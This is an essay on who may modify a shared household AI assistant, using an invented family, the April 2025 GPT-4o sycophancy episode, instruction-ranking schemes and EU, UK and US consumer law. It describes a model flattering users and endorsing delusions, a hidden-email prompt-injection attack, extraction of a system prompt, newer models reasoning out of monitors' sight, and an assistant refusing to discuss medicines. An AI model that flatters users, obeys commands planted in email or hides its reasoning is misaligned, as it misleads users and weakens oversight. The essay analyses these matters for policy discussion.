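# Who may change a personal AI assistant that several people share

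## What it means to change a shared assistant, and who is affected

A shared AI assistant is a program that several people in one household use for schedules, reminders, questions and sometimes companionship, and that a company runs on its own computers. Google's CC became one in September 2026, when *The new CC, an AI agent built for families* (Shane, 2026) announced on Google's blog that the company was extending it from single users to groups, starting with families. Such an assistant changes often. The company can replace the underlying model, or a household member can alter a setting, and the change also affects people who did not make it. Who may make such changes, and what the others can expect when someone does, is unsettled in law, product design and ethics.

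The household version of CC has its own Google account. Members share things with it much as they would with a friend's account (Oberoi, 2026, *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family's unpaid intern*). They can send it a single email, a receipt or a PDF, or have Gmail forward everything from a child's school. CC uses these to build a family calendar, a task list and a daily brief that all the members receive. It can fill in a permission slip or plan the week's meals, but it does not submit forms or make payments on its own.

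Who governs CC is less clear. Oberoi reports that up to six people can "manage and collaborate with" the agent, and HelenTech's *Google、AI エージェント「CC」を米国で家族・グループ向けにも拡大* (2026) also reports that all six can manage it as well as use it. Begeek's *Google relance CC, son agent IA pour gérer la famille* (2026), which draws on Google's privacy FAQ, adds that the agent cannot add or remove family members or search anyone's individual inbox. A person must therefore add and remove members, but Begeek does not report who, and neither Begeek nor Oberoi describes what happens when two of the six want different things. Google does rank people in its other household products. The person who creates an ordinary family group, also capped at six, becomes its "family manager", and in the Google Home app, Admins can remove people but Members cannot. CC may have a similar ranking in its settings that the early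 coverage missed.

Children cannot join the group. *Google Turns CC Into a Family AI Agent* (Blake, 2026) reports that Google limits the household version to adults in the United States with personal accounts, and that CC answers only members of the group. Yet school email is the usual example of what to share with CC, and HelenTech also mentions hospital email. A ten-year-old's appointments and school notices can therefore appear on the family calendar, even though he cannot directly ask CC what information it has about him or correct it.

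### Where a change can happen

From here on, "modification" means any change to how the assistant behaves. It can happen at five layers, each accessible to different people.

The deepest layer is the model, the trained network that produces the replies. Blake reports that each household's CC runs on Google's Gemini models in an isolated cloud computer. Only Google can therefore replace the model. A replacement changes the assistant's vocabulary, its patience, how it handles vague questions and which subjects it declines, all at once. No developer can list all the differences beforehand, because nobody has tried every conversation on both versions.

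Google's *Gemini for Home* describes a voice assistant for home speakers that now keeps track of a conversation, so someone whose dishwasher won't drain can ask what to check next without starting over. Most people would call that an improvement, but it also changes the manner of an assistant the household already talks to. To get early access, a person opens the Home app and goes through the home's settings. Because the speakers are in shared rooms, one person can change the assistant for everyone within earshot.

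The developer also gives the model standing instructions, called the system prompt, before each conversation. These can set the tone, rule out topics and specify when the model should ask before acting. The developer can rewrite them in an afternoon, and the household may see no new version number or message. Users often cannot tell a change in the instructions from a change in the model. If an assistant stops answering a question that it answered last week, the cause could be a new model, a new sentence in the instructions or a filter in the surrounding software, and only the developer knows which.

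Account settings are the layer that households can see. They determine who belongs to the group, whose email the assistant receives and what it may do with that email. The account holder, who bought or registered the assistant and has its administrator controls, usually controls these settings. CC differs in that each member decides what to share. Children generally get less control. When a child's account joins a Google Home, Google turns off the child's access to settings and activity records by default.

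The fourth layer is memory and persona, meaning the facts the assistant retains about people and the manner it adopts with them. When Google (2025) launched CC that December, it served one person, who steered it by writing to it. In the household version, Oberoi reports, the memory grows as family members use it, adding details such as a favourite restaurant or a regular grocery item, so someone can modify the assistant without deciding to. For example, a grandmother who mentions a restaurant often enough may shift what CC suggests to everyone.

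Taking something out of memory is harder than putting it in, at least in the one-person version of CC. Google Labs' help page, *CC*, warns that deleting an email from Gmail does not remove it from CC's memory, and that a user who wants to clear everything has to disconnect from the service. That is a nuisance for one user, but if the same rule applied to a group, the others might lose the memory they had built up when one member wanted her information removed.

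The last kind of change is withdrawal, when the developer ends the assistant or turns it into something else. CC has already changed form twice in nine months. *Google Gives Families Their Own AI Agent To Manage Daily Chaos* (Lilly, 2026) recounts that Google brought the morning briefing into its Gemini app as Daily Brief in May 2026. Four months later Google rebuilt CC around the household, because, it says, users had asked for more help with running busy homes. Google invited existing American users to upgrade, which is gentler than forcing them to switch, though Blake does not report how long people who ignore the invitation can keep what they have. An account holder can also withdraw an assistant by cancelling the subscription or unplugging the device, and someone who relied on it every morning would see little difference between that and withdrawal by the developer.

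### The people involved and the powers they might hold

Four kinds of party recur in disputes about these changes. The developer builds or supplies the assistant and can alter it remotely. The account holder has the administrator controls and counts as the purchaser in disputes about payment. Daily users talk to the assistant regularly, whether or not they pay for it or control anything. Dependents are children, patients and others who rely on the assistant, or on someone who uses it to look after them, and who have little power to choose another assistant or go without one. One person can fit several of these descriptions, such as a patient who uses the assistant every day and is therefore both a daily user and a dependent.

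Designers also use the term "principal" for a person whose instructions or interests the assistant should act on. The instructions and interests can belong to different people. For example, the agent works partly for the benefit of the child whose school emails go into CC, but it takes no orders from him.

"Authority" over a modification includes at least six powers, and much disagreement comes from one side claiming one of them while the other side denies a different one.

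- To decide is to make the change. This is the decision right, and for the model and the standing instructions the developer alone holds it in practice.
- To refuse is to stop a change from taking effect. On a personal assistant a refusal concerns one person. On a shared one it either binds everybody or obliges the developer to keep two versions running in the same house.
- A person whom the decider consults gets to speak before the change, and the decider has to weigh the answer but may still go ahead.
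- Notification is only being told. Its value depends on timing: a month's notice lets a family arrange something else, while a message afterwards explains what has already gone wrong.
- To leave is to stop using the assistant, preferably taking one's data along. This power is worth little to someone who could not set up a replacement, or whose carer will go on using the assistant on his behalf.
- To contest is to challenge the change once it has happened and to seek an explanation, compensation or a rollback, which returns the assistant to its earlier behaviour.

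A person can have any one of these powers without the others. Google Labs told users of the one-person CC that they could disconnect at any time, but they had no say over the next Gemini model. The household version asks a user for permission before it carries out a task, which Begeek rightly welcomes, but these requests cover only individual tasks. A family can approve every form CC fills in and still have no say in how it will behave next month.

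### One household, three changes

In an invented household, a woman buys an assistant for the home she shares with her father and her ten-year-old son. Her father has early dementia. On most days he can say clearly what he wants, and he asks the assistant what day it is, who is coming and whether he has taken his morning tablets. The boy uses it for homework and sometimes just to talk. A paid carer, who comes on weekdays, checks the father's routine with it and leaves notes for the evening. The daughter pays for the assistant and is the account holder. The purchase and the diagnosis don't settle whether she is also her father's surrogate, with authority to decide for him where he cannot decide alone.

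Change A is a security patch. The developer discovers that a stranger can hide commands in an email and get the assistant to reveal the family's calendar, and fixes the flaw overnight. All four people in the house benefit, the father perhaps most, because the calendar shows when he is alone. It also shows the carer's working hours. But patches sometimes break things. If this one stops the assistant from opening attachments, and the carer's agency sends her schedule as an attachment, she loses a tool she relied on and may spend a morning finding out why. The developer has to act quickly, since announcing the flaw before fixing it would tell attackers where to look. If the daughter could refuse the patch, refusing would leave her father, her son and the carer exposed along with herself.

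Then, in change B, the developer replaces the model. The new one is brisker and no longer discusses the father's medicines. The developer now has a model that is probably better at most tasks, one fewer old version to maintain, and less risk of giving someone a wrong dose. Google Labs has shown similar caution before, telling people in its sign-up notice for the one-person CC to consult a qualified professional on medical matters.

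The change may protect the father from a dangerous answer. But he also loses a routine he relied on each morning, and he will probably find the assistant's new manner harder to get used to than the others do. He might not realise that anything has changed, and might think the assistant refuses because he made a mistake. He now takes his questions about tablets to the carer, whose job may not allow her to answer some of them. The boy may get better help with fractions but miss the old jokes. The assistant no longer does one of the jobs the daughter bought it to do, though she may also be relieved that a machine has stopped advising her father on pills.

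In change C, the daughter sets the assistant to report her father's and her son's conversations to her. Products on sale already come close to this. Google's *What's new*, written for developers of home devices, describes cameras that can identify specific events and a chat feature that can answer whether the dog chewed the shoe on the couch. A user could easily ask a similar question about a grandfather.

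The reports could alert the daughter to a missed tablet, a caller asking for bank details, or other children bullying her son, but she risks losing her father's and son's trust once they find out. The father may be able to stay at home longer, but he can no longer tell the assistant his worries in private. The son might get help sooner with something serious, but he might also stop asking the assistant questions he was too embarrassed to ask his mother. The setting isn't aimed at the carer, but the reports could include her side of any conversation with the father that the assistant picks up, so the daughter would in effect be listening to her at work.

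The developer's position is different here too, because it built the setting that makes this change possible but did not choose the change. It gains a feature that some families will pay for, and it now holds private conversations, including some of a child's. In change B, when the assistant goes silent about the medicines, the daughter is her father's most likely ally against the company. In change C, she makes the decision he might want to stop, and only the company can limit what her setting does.

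## The case for the developer's final say

The developer's claim to the final say is strongest in change A, the overnight security patch. If the daughter could refuse it, every other household would need the same power. The developer would then have to either hold the patch back until everyone agreed, which in practice means never, or keep running the flawed version for the households that refused.

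A developer that lets households refuse updates may have to maintain several old versions of its model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company released five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then the default model in its ChatGPT assistant. If households could have refused each one, they might have ended up on six different versions. Each time somebody found a new way to hide commands in an email, engineers would have had to repair and test all six, including the ones hardly anyone still used. Households that refused an update would also not yet have known what flaw they were keeping.

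The developer also knows things that no household can. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini, a small model, less than a week after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update was meant to improve the length of replies, but automated monitoring then detected a rise in flagged content. One flagged reply looks like bad luck to the person who gets it, because a rise in the rate is visible only across a great many accounts.

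The flaw in change A also puts people outside the household at risk. It exposes the carer's working hours, and a stranger who took over the assistant might be able to write to everyone in the family's address book. The daughter can accept a risk for herself and perhaps for her son, but she has no right to accept it for the carer or for the people in the address book, who will never hear that she had a choice. Only the developer can act for all of them at once.

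Finally, if the assistant gives the father a wrong dose, his family will probably seek compensation from the developer, whether or not product liability law supports them. It would be odd to hold a company responsible for a product it is forbidden to repair. But liability also gives the company interests of its own. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm as one of its three goals. A developer that might have to pay for a wrong dose, but not for a lost morning routine, has a reason to stop the assistant from discussing medicines, even if the father would be safer with careful answers than with none.

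Even at its strongest, the argument justifies only letting the developer decide, without households being able to refuse. It does not justify keeping quiet about a patch once it is safe to describe, or ignoring the carer when she reports that her attachments no longer open.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI accidentally tested these claims in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o and ChatGPT began flattering people and agreeing with them far too readily. According to VentureBeat (2025), users widely reported that it supported even delusions and destructive ideas.

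OpenAI later explained how it trains such updates. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some signals measure correctness or safety, and others measure whether users like the reply. For the April update, the company changed how it used user feedback, memory and recent data, and it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably added to the problem because people sometimes reward a reply for agreeing with them. The company called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

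The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid breaking anything else. Free users got the old model back first. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said on 29 April that paying users would follow later that day (The Decoder, 2025), so some subscribers had the faulty version for about five days.

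OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model through prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, those users seemed to like it. None of the tests that could stop a launch measured sycophancy, though the company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some of the experts who talk with each model before release said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update on the strength of the test results, a decision it has since described as "the wrong call".

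It had not announced the update either, because it expected the effects to be subtle. Outsiders had to find out for themselves what had changed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the model into revealing its system prompt and compared it with the one in use after the rollback.

A defender of the developer's final say can point out that OpenAI reversed the change in about a day for a service with 500 million weekly users, a figure from its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If households had a right to refuse changes, they could have refused the rollback too, and some presumably would have, since the people in the trial had liked the flattering version. Someone whose delusion the assistant was encouraging might have kept it longest.

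But the same control had put the fault into every household within two days. If the father in the invented household had told his assistant that week that he was giving up his tablets, it might have praised him for it, and his daughter would have had no warning to watch for a problem. A household that could delay changes to the assistant's manner for two weeks would have avoided the fault entirely.

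The episode also weakens the claim that the developer sees best. OpenAI had data from across its user base, and that data misled it. Clicks and usage figures show whether someone liked a reply, but little about how a month of such replies affects them. The useful warning came from a few people who had spent time with the model. Letting users decide by rating replies has a problem too, because ratings helped cause the episode.

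Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained to Fortune that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted, since its Model Spec has a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had the final say on whether to release the model, but much less control over how it behaved.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec also sets out whose instructions the company's models should follow. It uses "developer" more narrowly, to mean a business that builds a product on those models, so both OpenAI and that business have authority over a household assistant the business makes.

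OpenAI puts every instruction at one of five levels, and higher levels override lower ones. Root rules are at the top, and nobody can override them in a conversation. They include bans on sexual content involving minors and on detailed help with weapons. System rules are second. Only OpenAI can set them, and it can vary them, for example by the user's age. The developer's instructions are third and the user's are fourth. Guidelines on matters such as tone are last, and a user can override them without mentioning them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. In a later account of the scheme, OpenAI describes a relatively small set of hard rules and a larger set of defaults.

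Text in a web page, an attachment or a tool's output has no authority unless someone with authority delegates it to that text. This rule is the defence against the attack in change A.

OpenAI says it lets businesses restrict their users so freely because it trusts that businesses with overly restrictive rules will do worse in an open market. Competition may protect the daughter, who can cancel and buy something else, but it does little for her father, who can't easily switch.

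OpenAI revised the Spec in December 2025 and again in August 2026. The changes include more guidance on conversations with teenagers, and the release notes list no change to the order of authority.

When several people share an assistant, OpenAI's chain of command gives them all the same role, "user", and does not rank them. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one wins. So if a father asks for a reminder at eight and his daughter then cancels it, the cancellation stands until he asks again. This rule makes sense when one person changes her mind, but it is arbitrary when two people disagree. OpenAI comes closer to a fixed rule for longer tasks, where the model must keep to an agreed scope and only the "original user or developer" can approve a change to it. OpenAI also considers people who are only listening. In its sample answer about whether the tooth fairy is real,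 the assistant stays vague because the person asking may be a parent with a child beside them.

Anthropic's summary of the document that governs the values of its Claude models lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the "operators" that build products on the models, and end users. The document itself, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lets operators shape what Claude does within limits that Anthropic sets, and lets users adjust it within what the operator allows. Some protections hold whatever the operator wants. For instance, Claude should tell people what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. In change B, the assistant would at least tell the father plainly that it no longer discusses medicines, and he might then be less likely to think the mistake was his.

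Askell and colleagues are more explicit than OpenAI about how an assistant should treat several users. They let the operator, the company that built the product, decide which member of the household has authority over what, so one person may direct Claude in some areas but not in others. If the operator doesn't decide, Claude should still respect each user's right to make decisions about their own life, but people who share a home often disagree about whose decision something is. The father's tablets, for example, are his business, but on his worse days they are perhaps his daughter's too.

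The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, observes that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of operators and users, and that a company might find this uncomfortable to discuss in public. He is less satisfied with the constitution's discussion of the more specific guidelines Anthropic can add, finding it brief and abstract. One of its few examples is where to draw lines on medical advice, which is also the subject of change B. Shany finds it unclear what sources such guidelines draw on or how they rank against one another.

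Both rankings determine which instruction a model should follow within a conversation. They don't cover who may replace the model or rewrite the ranking, and in each case the company holds that power. Neither company promises that its models keep to the ranking. OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Askell and colleagues make a similar admission about Claude.

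### Urgent repairs and ordinary changes

Most updates are nothing like change A. In January 2026 OpenAI rewrote the standing instructions of one ChatGPT model to make it more conversational, and in March it cut back on "teaser-style" phrases in another. In May it gave a third a more natural style with fewer bullet points, and in the same update removed canvas, a feature for working on writing and code. Announcing such a change a month early would not help an attacker. A household that kept the old style a while longer would not endanger its neighbours, and a lawsuit over formatting is unlikely. Developers usually reserve the right to make these changes in their terms, but that right does not give them a good reason to make the changes without asking. The safety argument applies even less to a price rise, where the developer knows its own costs and the household knows what the service is worth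 to it.

The boundary between tone and safety is not clear, though. Sycophancy is a matter of tone, and OpenAI reasonably treated it as a safety concern. A developer could describe almost any change of manner as a safety concern.

The remaining argument for giving developers the final say over ordinary changes is mostly the cost of running more than one version, which developers accept when it suits them. Paying users could keep canvas for a limited time through older models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that ChatGPT users moved to updated models in August 2026, while people using ChatGPT Work or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, stayed on the July versions. OpenAI's notice before retiring a model has ranged from about two weeks for GPT-4o to 90 days for o3. Developers can evidently delay changes, but it is harder to say how long a delay a household should get and who should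 pay for it.

The developer's authority also depends on knowing what its own changes do, and that knowledge is incomplete. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at its Standard and Light settings. It also mistakenly shortened the time at the Extended setting, which people choose for more careful work, and took more than three weeks to fix the error. The effects of retraining are much harder to check than thinking time, which is a setting that engineers can look up.

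Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training, meant to give a model good values and conduct, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A developer might train the new model in change B to take care with questions about doses, and get good results when testing it on clearly worded questions. That care may not carry over when the father asks whether he has had the white one yet. In April 2025 OpenAI had the opposite problem, when adjustments to feedback and memory altered the model's manner in conversations of every kind.

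Lindsey also worries that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, because researchers check models partly by reading their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer's ability to see what its own model is doing is a large part of the case for its final say, and in this respect that ability may be getting worse. Lindsey's team is working on methods for inspecting a model's internal activity directly.

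The developer's uncertainty about a change doesn't make the household any better at predicting its effects. The daughter can test a model only on her own family. Uncertainty is a reason for the developer to make changes slowly and in ways it can undo, but it is a weaker reason to hand the decision to someone who knows less.

Developers reply that they don't need perfect foresight if they test widely, release in stages and watch what happens. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to treat faults of personality, reliability and honesty as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it couldn't measure them exactly. It also promised to test for sycophancy, try some updates early with volunteers, and announce even subtle changes, including their known limitations. Some later practice fits those promises. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well models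 follow the Spec, and OpenAI published a system card, its usual form of safety report, with the August 2026 update.

Releasing in stages limits how many people a fault reaches, but it catches only what someone is measuring. The April 2025 update had been through a small trial, and the users in it rated it well. Shared homes are hard to monitor this way. When the new model in change B stops talking about tablets, the father may just stop asking, and the company will still see an account that the rest of the family uses every day. If the daughter has volunteered for early versions, her father and son are in the trial too.

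## The case for the purchaser, and what consumer law gives the buyer

After change B, the daughter pays the same price for an assistant that no longer does one of the jobs she bought it to do. She can object without knowing how the developer trains its models. She paid for the assistant, she may own the device it speaks through, and she keeps the household running. These grounds support different powers, and some support much less than they seem to.

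The buyer's most obvious argument is that she paid. She and the company agreed a price for a service the company had described, and the company then changed the service while the price stayed the same. A shop couldn't take back part of a dishwasher it had sold her, but a subscription usually buys only a month of service at a time, and many people subscribe to an AI assistant partly because they expect it to improve. Paying for a month gives her a good claim to that month's service as described, and to an honest account of the next month's service before she pays again. It gives her little claim to the same assistant next year, unless she paid for the year in advance or bought a device that is useless without it.

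### Owning a device that its maker can still change

If the assistant speaks through a speaker on the kitchen shelf, the daughter owns the speaker, but legal scholars have long asked what such ownership is worth. In *The Tethered Economy*, Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski (2019) describe products as "tethered" when they stay connected to the seller after the sale and depend on the seller to work normally. The connection lets the seller send security patches, but it also lets the seller remove a feature or shut the product down, which the seller of an ordinary lamp cannot do. *Digital Fairness in the EU*, a position paper from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that this kind of remote control turns ownership into "a conditional rental".

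Buyers often don't know they have agreed to this. In *What We Buy When We "Buy Now"*, Perzanowski and Hoofnagle (2017) surveyed nearly 1,300 online consumers about digital films, books and music. A large share wrongly believed they could use and pass on a digital copy as they could a physical one, and a short notice on the product page reduced the error. People may have more realistic expectations of an assistant than of an e-book, but the word "buy" on a speaker's box probably misleads some of them in the same way.

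Owning the speaker still doesn't give the daughter ownership of the model, which runs on the company's computers. She has a decent argument against an update that disables something the speaker could do by itself, such as playing an alarm, but owning the speaker doesn't oblige the company to keep an old model running. An owner could more plausibly demand the freedom to connect the speaker to somebody else's assistant. EFF asks lawmakers for roughly that when it calls for products that work with other companies' services and for limits on restrictions that sellers impose after a sale.

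Video-game players have already tried the more ambitious claim. The Stop Killing Games campaign wants publishers to leave games playable after they stop supporting them. Its petition drew over a million signatures, and it had a hearing in the European Parliament, according to Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026). In June 2026 the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, still declined to pursue such a law. It said that existing copyright and intellectual property law prevented it from forcing publishers to preserve games, according to Washenko's *The EU won't pursue a mandatory game preservation law* (2026). A publisher can often let players run an old game on their own computers, but few households could run a large AI model, so a duty to preserve an assistant would cost the developer much more.

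The daughter's responsibility for the home gives her a different argument. If the assistant stops discussing medicines, she has to find another way to make sure her father takes his tablets, and if it stops opening attachments, the carer will ring her. Someone with those duties needs warning and time to arrange something else. But this argument depends on what the others in the house need, and they may disagree with her about that, so it is a better reason to tell her in advance than to let her decide for everyone.

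The purchaser's remaining complaint is that the assistant she now has is not the one she bought. She can make this complaint without a theory of ownership, and consumer law covers it more fully than any of her others.

### Article 19 of the EU Digital Content Directive

The most specific rule is in the European Union's Digital Content Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/770*, 2019). The directive covers contracts in which a business, the "trader", supplies digital content or services to a consumer. Article 19, on modifications, applies to contracts made on or after 1 January 2022.

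Article 19 covers only changes that go beyond keeping the service "in conformity", which means matching the contract and doing what people can reasonably expect of a service of that kind. Security updates are part of conformity, so the developer, as the trader, must supply them. Change A fixes a security flaw, so it falls outside Article 19 and gives the daughter no right to leave.

For any other change to a service that runs over time, the trader has to meet these conditions:

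- The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it.
- The change must not cost the consumer anything extra.
- The trader must tell the consumer about it clearly and comprehensibly.
- If the change harms her access to the service or her use of it in more than a minor way, the trader must also tell her reasonably in advance, on a durable medium, what will change and when. The notice must explain her right to end the contract or, if the trader offers this, her option to keep the old version.

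The requirement of a valid reason, apparently the buyer's main safeguard, may not prevent many changes. In a clause-by-clause analysis of the article, *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader*, Farinha (2021) lists reasons that a court might accept, including improving features, increasing users' engagement, making room for advertising and limiting the company's liability to third parties. He adds that validity depends on the service and on good faith, and that a change need not benefit the consumer. In change B, the developer could probably satisfy a court by citing the danger of wrong doses, provided its contract mentions safety or something similar.

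The ban on extra cost is stricter. Farinha interprets it to mean that a trader may not move a feature from the free version to a paid one, or make the consumer buy a more powerful device to keep using the service. If the developer removed the medicine conversations from the basic assistant and sold them as a health package, it would breach the ban however good its reasons were.

A durable medium is one that the consumer can keep and consult later, such as a letter or an email. Farinha points out that nearly all the directive's examples work independently of the service. A message that the speaker reads out would not be enough for a harmful change, and the father might be the only person to hear it. The directive doesn't set a number of days for "reasonably in advance", but it gives the consumer 30 days to end the contract free of charge. That period starts from the notice or the change, whichever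 is later, so a company can't use it up by sending its notice early.

The consumer loses the right to leave if the trader lets them keep the unmodified version at no additional cost and that version stays in conformity. Farinha stresses that offering this is the trader's option, not the consumer's right. Conformity includes security updates, so a developer that takes this route has to keep patching the old model. The developer's case for a final say relies on that expense, and many developers would presumably rather lose a few customers than bear it.

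He also describes how a trader could abuse the rule by bundling improvements that people want with a change that breaks Article 19, and relying on most consumers being too dependent on the service to leave. Consumers can then accept the whole bundle, give up the service or, if the trader allows it, stay on an old version without the improvements. A change that fails the conditions counts as a lack of conformity, so the consumer can demand a remedy, but she has to notice the breach and pursue it.

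### Whether change B would let the daughter leave

Replacing the model almost certainly counts as a modification. Farinha reads the word broadly, to cover changes on the company's servers as well as on the consumer's device. One of his examples is Instagram's switch from showing posts in chronological order to ranking them by machine learning. A rewritten system prompt probably counts too, since it changes what the service does.

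The harder question is whether the harm is more than minor. Under the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, a court would assess this objectively, looking at the nature and purpose of the service and at the quality and functions normal for services of the same type. Farinha finds this test vague, and it makes the result depend heavily on how the company sold the assistant.

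If the company advertised the assistant as helping older people with their daily medicines, the loss is serious. It may also mean that the service no longer conforms to the contract, and the daughter could then also ask the company to restore the function or reduce the price. If she bought a general household assistant, and its competitors also decline to discuss medicines, a court might well call the loss minor. The company would then owe her only a clear message. Between those cases the answer is uncertain, though losing something the household used every morning seems more than a minor harm.

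The new model's brisk manner would probably not meet the threshold by itself, though the father may suffer more from it than from the missing function. Under an objective test of what is normal for the service, one user's dementia counts for little unless the company had people like him in mind when it sold the product.

Article 19 requires clear information about even minor changes, with no exception for changes that a developer expects to be subtle. That expectation was OpenAI's reason for not announcing the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter people. A company could argue that routine tuning only keeps a service in conformity, but this argument is weaker when the update changes how the assistant responds in every kind of conversation.

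The directive also applies to free assistants when the consumer provides personal data instead of money, unless the trader uses the data only to supply the service or to comply with the law. It would cover a free assistant that uses a family's messages to target advertising, but might not cover one that uses them only to fill in the family's calendar. The conditions in Article 19 and the threshold of minor harm are the same whether the consumer provides money or data, but a consumer who provided only data has no money to get back. She can, however, end the contract over even a minor lack of conformity, which a paying customer can't do.

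A buyer with a device may have less protection than one with only a subscription. The Digital Content Directive doesn't cover software or services that come with a product under the sales contract and that the product needs to perform its functions. The EU's directive on the sale of goods (2019/771) covers these instead. It requires updates and conformity but has no counterpart to Article 19 of the Digital Content Directive. So if the daughter bought a speaker with the assistant included, and a change makes the assistant worse for her family but the speaker still conforms to the contract, she may have no right to end the contract, even though she has a stronger claim to own something than a subscriber does.

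If she does have that right and uses it, the company refunds any money she paid in advance for the period after the change. She can retrieve her personal data and content, and the company must generally stop using them. She must also stop using the service, so the right that protects her from a bad change also leaves her father and son without the assistant.

### The United Kingdom, unfair terms and the United States

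The United Kingdom left the EU before member states had to apply the Digital Content Directive, and it uses its own Consumer Rights Act 2015. Under section 40, a trader may reserve the right to modify digital content, but the modified content must still be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. If the company had told the daughter that its assistant would answer questions about medicines, she could ask for a repair and, failing that, for some or all of her money back. If it had made no such promise, she would probably get nothing, because section 40 doesn't require notice or a right to end the contract when the modified content still meets those standards.

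The British rules on digital content also mostly depend on payment, so a free assistant falls outside them unless it comes with something the consumer pays for. It is unclear how far the rules cover an assistant that runs entirely on the company's computers, because a court might treat it as a service. The Act mainly requires that services be provided with reasonable care and skill.

Both legal systems also control the unilateral change clause, the contract term that lets the company alter the service. The annex to the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 lists terms that may be unfair, including terms that let the trader alter the contract without a valid reason specified in it, or alter any characteristic of the product or service without a valid reason. The British Act has a nearly identical list. For open-ended contracts, the annex allows a company to reserve the right to change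 the conditions if it must give reasonable notice and the consumer is free to leave.

The annex is only a guide. National courts decide whether a term creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense, contrary to good faith, and Farinha notes that what counts as unfair varies from case to case and between member states. An unfair term does not bind the consumer. If the daughter persuaded a court to strike out the clause, the developer would have had no contractual permission for change B and would not have met Article 19's first condition. She could then seek a remedy for the breach, but a court probably would not order the developer to bring back a retired model.

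In the United States, no federal statute sets conditions for removing a feature after sale. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but consumers can't sue under that law themselves. In 2016, FTC staff looked into a similar case, in which Nest, a sister company of Google, shut down the Revolv hub, a $300 device for controlling lights and other home equipment. Staff were concerned that the shutdown could cause serious harm that owners had no reasonable way to avoid. They closed the inquiry without action, partly because Nest had sold few hubs and was offering full refunds.

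Other cases have concerned what the seller said or concealed. In 2010 a Sony update removed the PlayStation 3's ability to run other operating systems, which Sony had advertised. Owners who refused the update lost access to Sony's online network. Sony later settled a class action for $3.75 million. Apple paid $113 million in 2020 to settle with more than thirty states, which accused it of hiding that its updates slowed older iPhones. Since both companies settled, neither case produced a ruling that a seller must leave a product's functions unchanged.

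State law adds warranties and general bans on deceptive trading. A promise that the assistant will discuss medicines could be an express warranty. The implied warranty that goods are fit for ordinary use helps less, because courts generally judge goods as they were at delivery, and a cloud service may not count as goods. Since 2025 California has restricted the use of words such as "buy" for digital goods that the seller can later take away, unless the seller makes clear that the customer is getting a licence. The law addresses the misunderstanding that Perzanowski and Hoofnagle measured, but it doesn't stop sellers from taking the goods away, and it exempts subscriptions that give access only while they last.

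The daughter would therefore do best in the EU if she has a separate contract for the assistant and the loss is more than minor. In Britain and America she would depend much more on what the company promised her before she paid.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. It followed a 2024 review which found that EU consumer law was only partially effective online and that the problems cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year (Busch, Fletcher and Ledger, 2026, *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*). The proposal is not law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions, and the rules would start to apply only 12 months after the act entered into force.

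According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the package would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, amend the Consumer Rights Directive and the ePrivacy Directive, and add a new regulation on enforcement. The Digital Content Directive is not on the list, so its Article 19 would stay as it is, with the same uncertain threshold and the same option for the trader to keep an old version running.

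Some of the proposed rules would still help a buyer after a change. According to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026), consumers would find it easier to cancel digital contracts and would have a right to reach a human in customer service. Easier cancellation would help the daughter if the company made change B and then hid the cancellation page. A human could tell her whether the silence about medicines is a fault or a decision. Before the proposal came out, Busch and colleagues, writing for a think tank whose members include Apple and TikTok, suggested limiting the right to reach a human to contracts above a certain value. Such a limit could exclude cheap and free assistants.

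The proposal would also confirm that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", the legal term for a choice that traders must not distort by unfair means (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* describes this provision as writing down an interpretation that had already emerged under the existing directive. If a developer made the assistant worse and hid the fact, the daughter could argue that the developer had misled her into staying. She would have to show deception, so an unwelcome change that the developer announced openly would not qualify.

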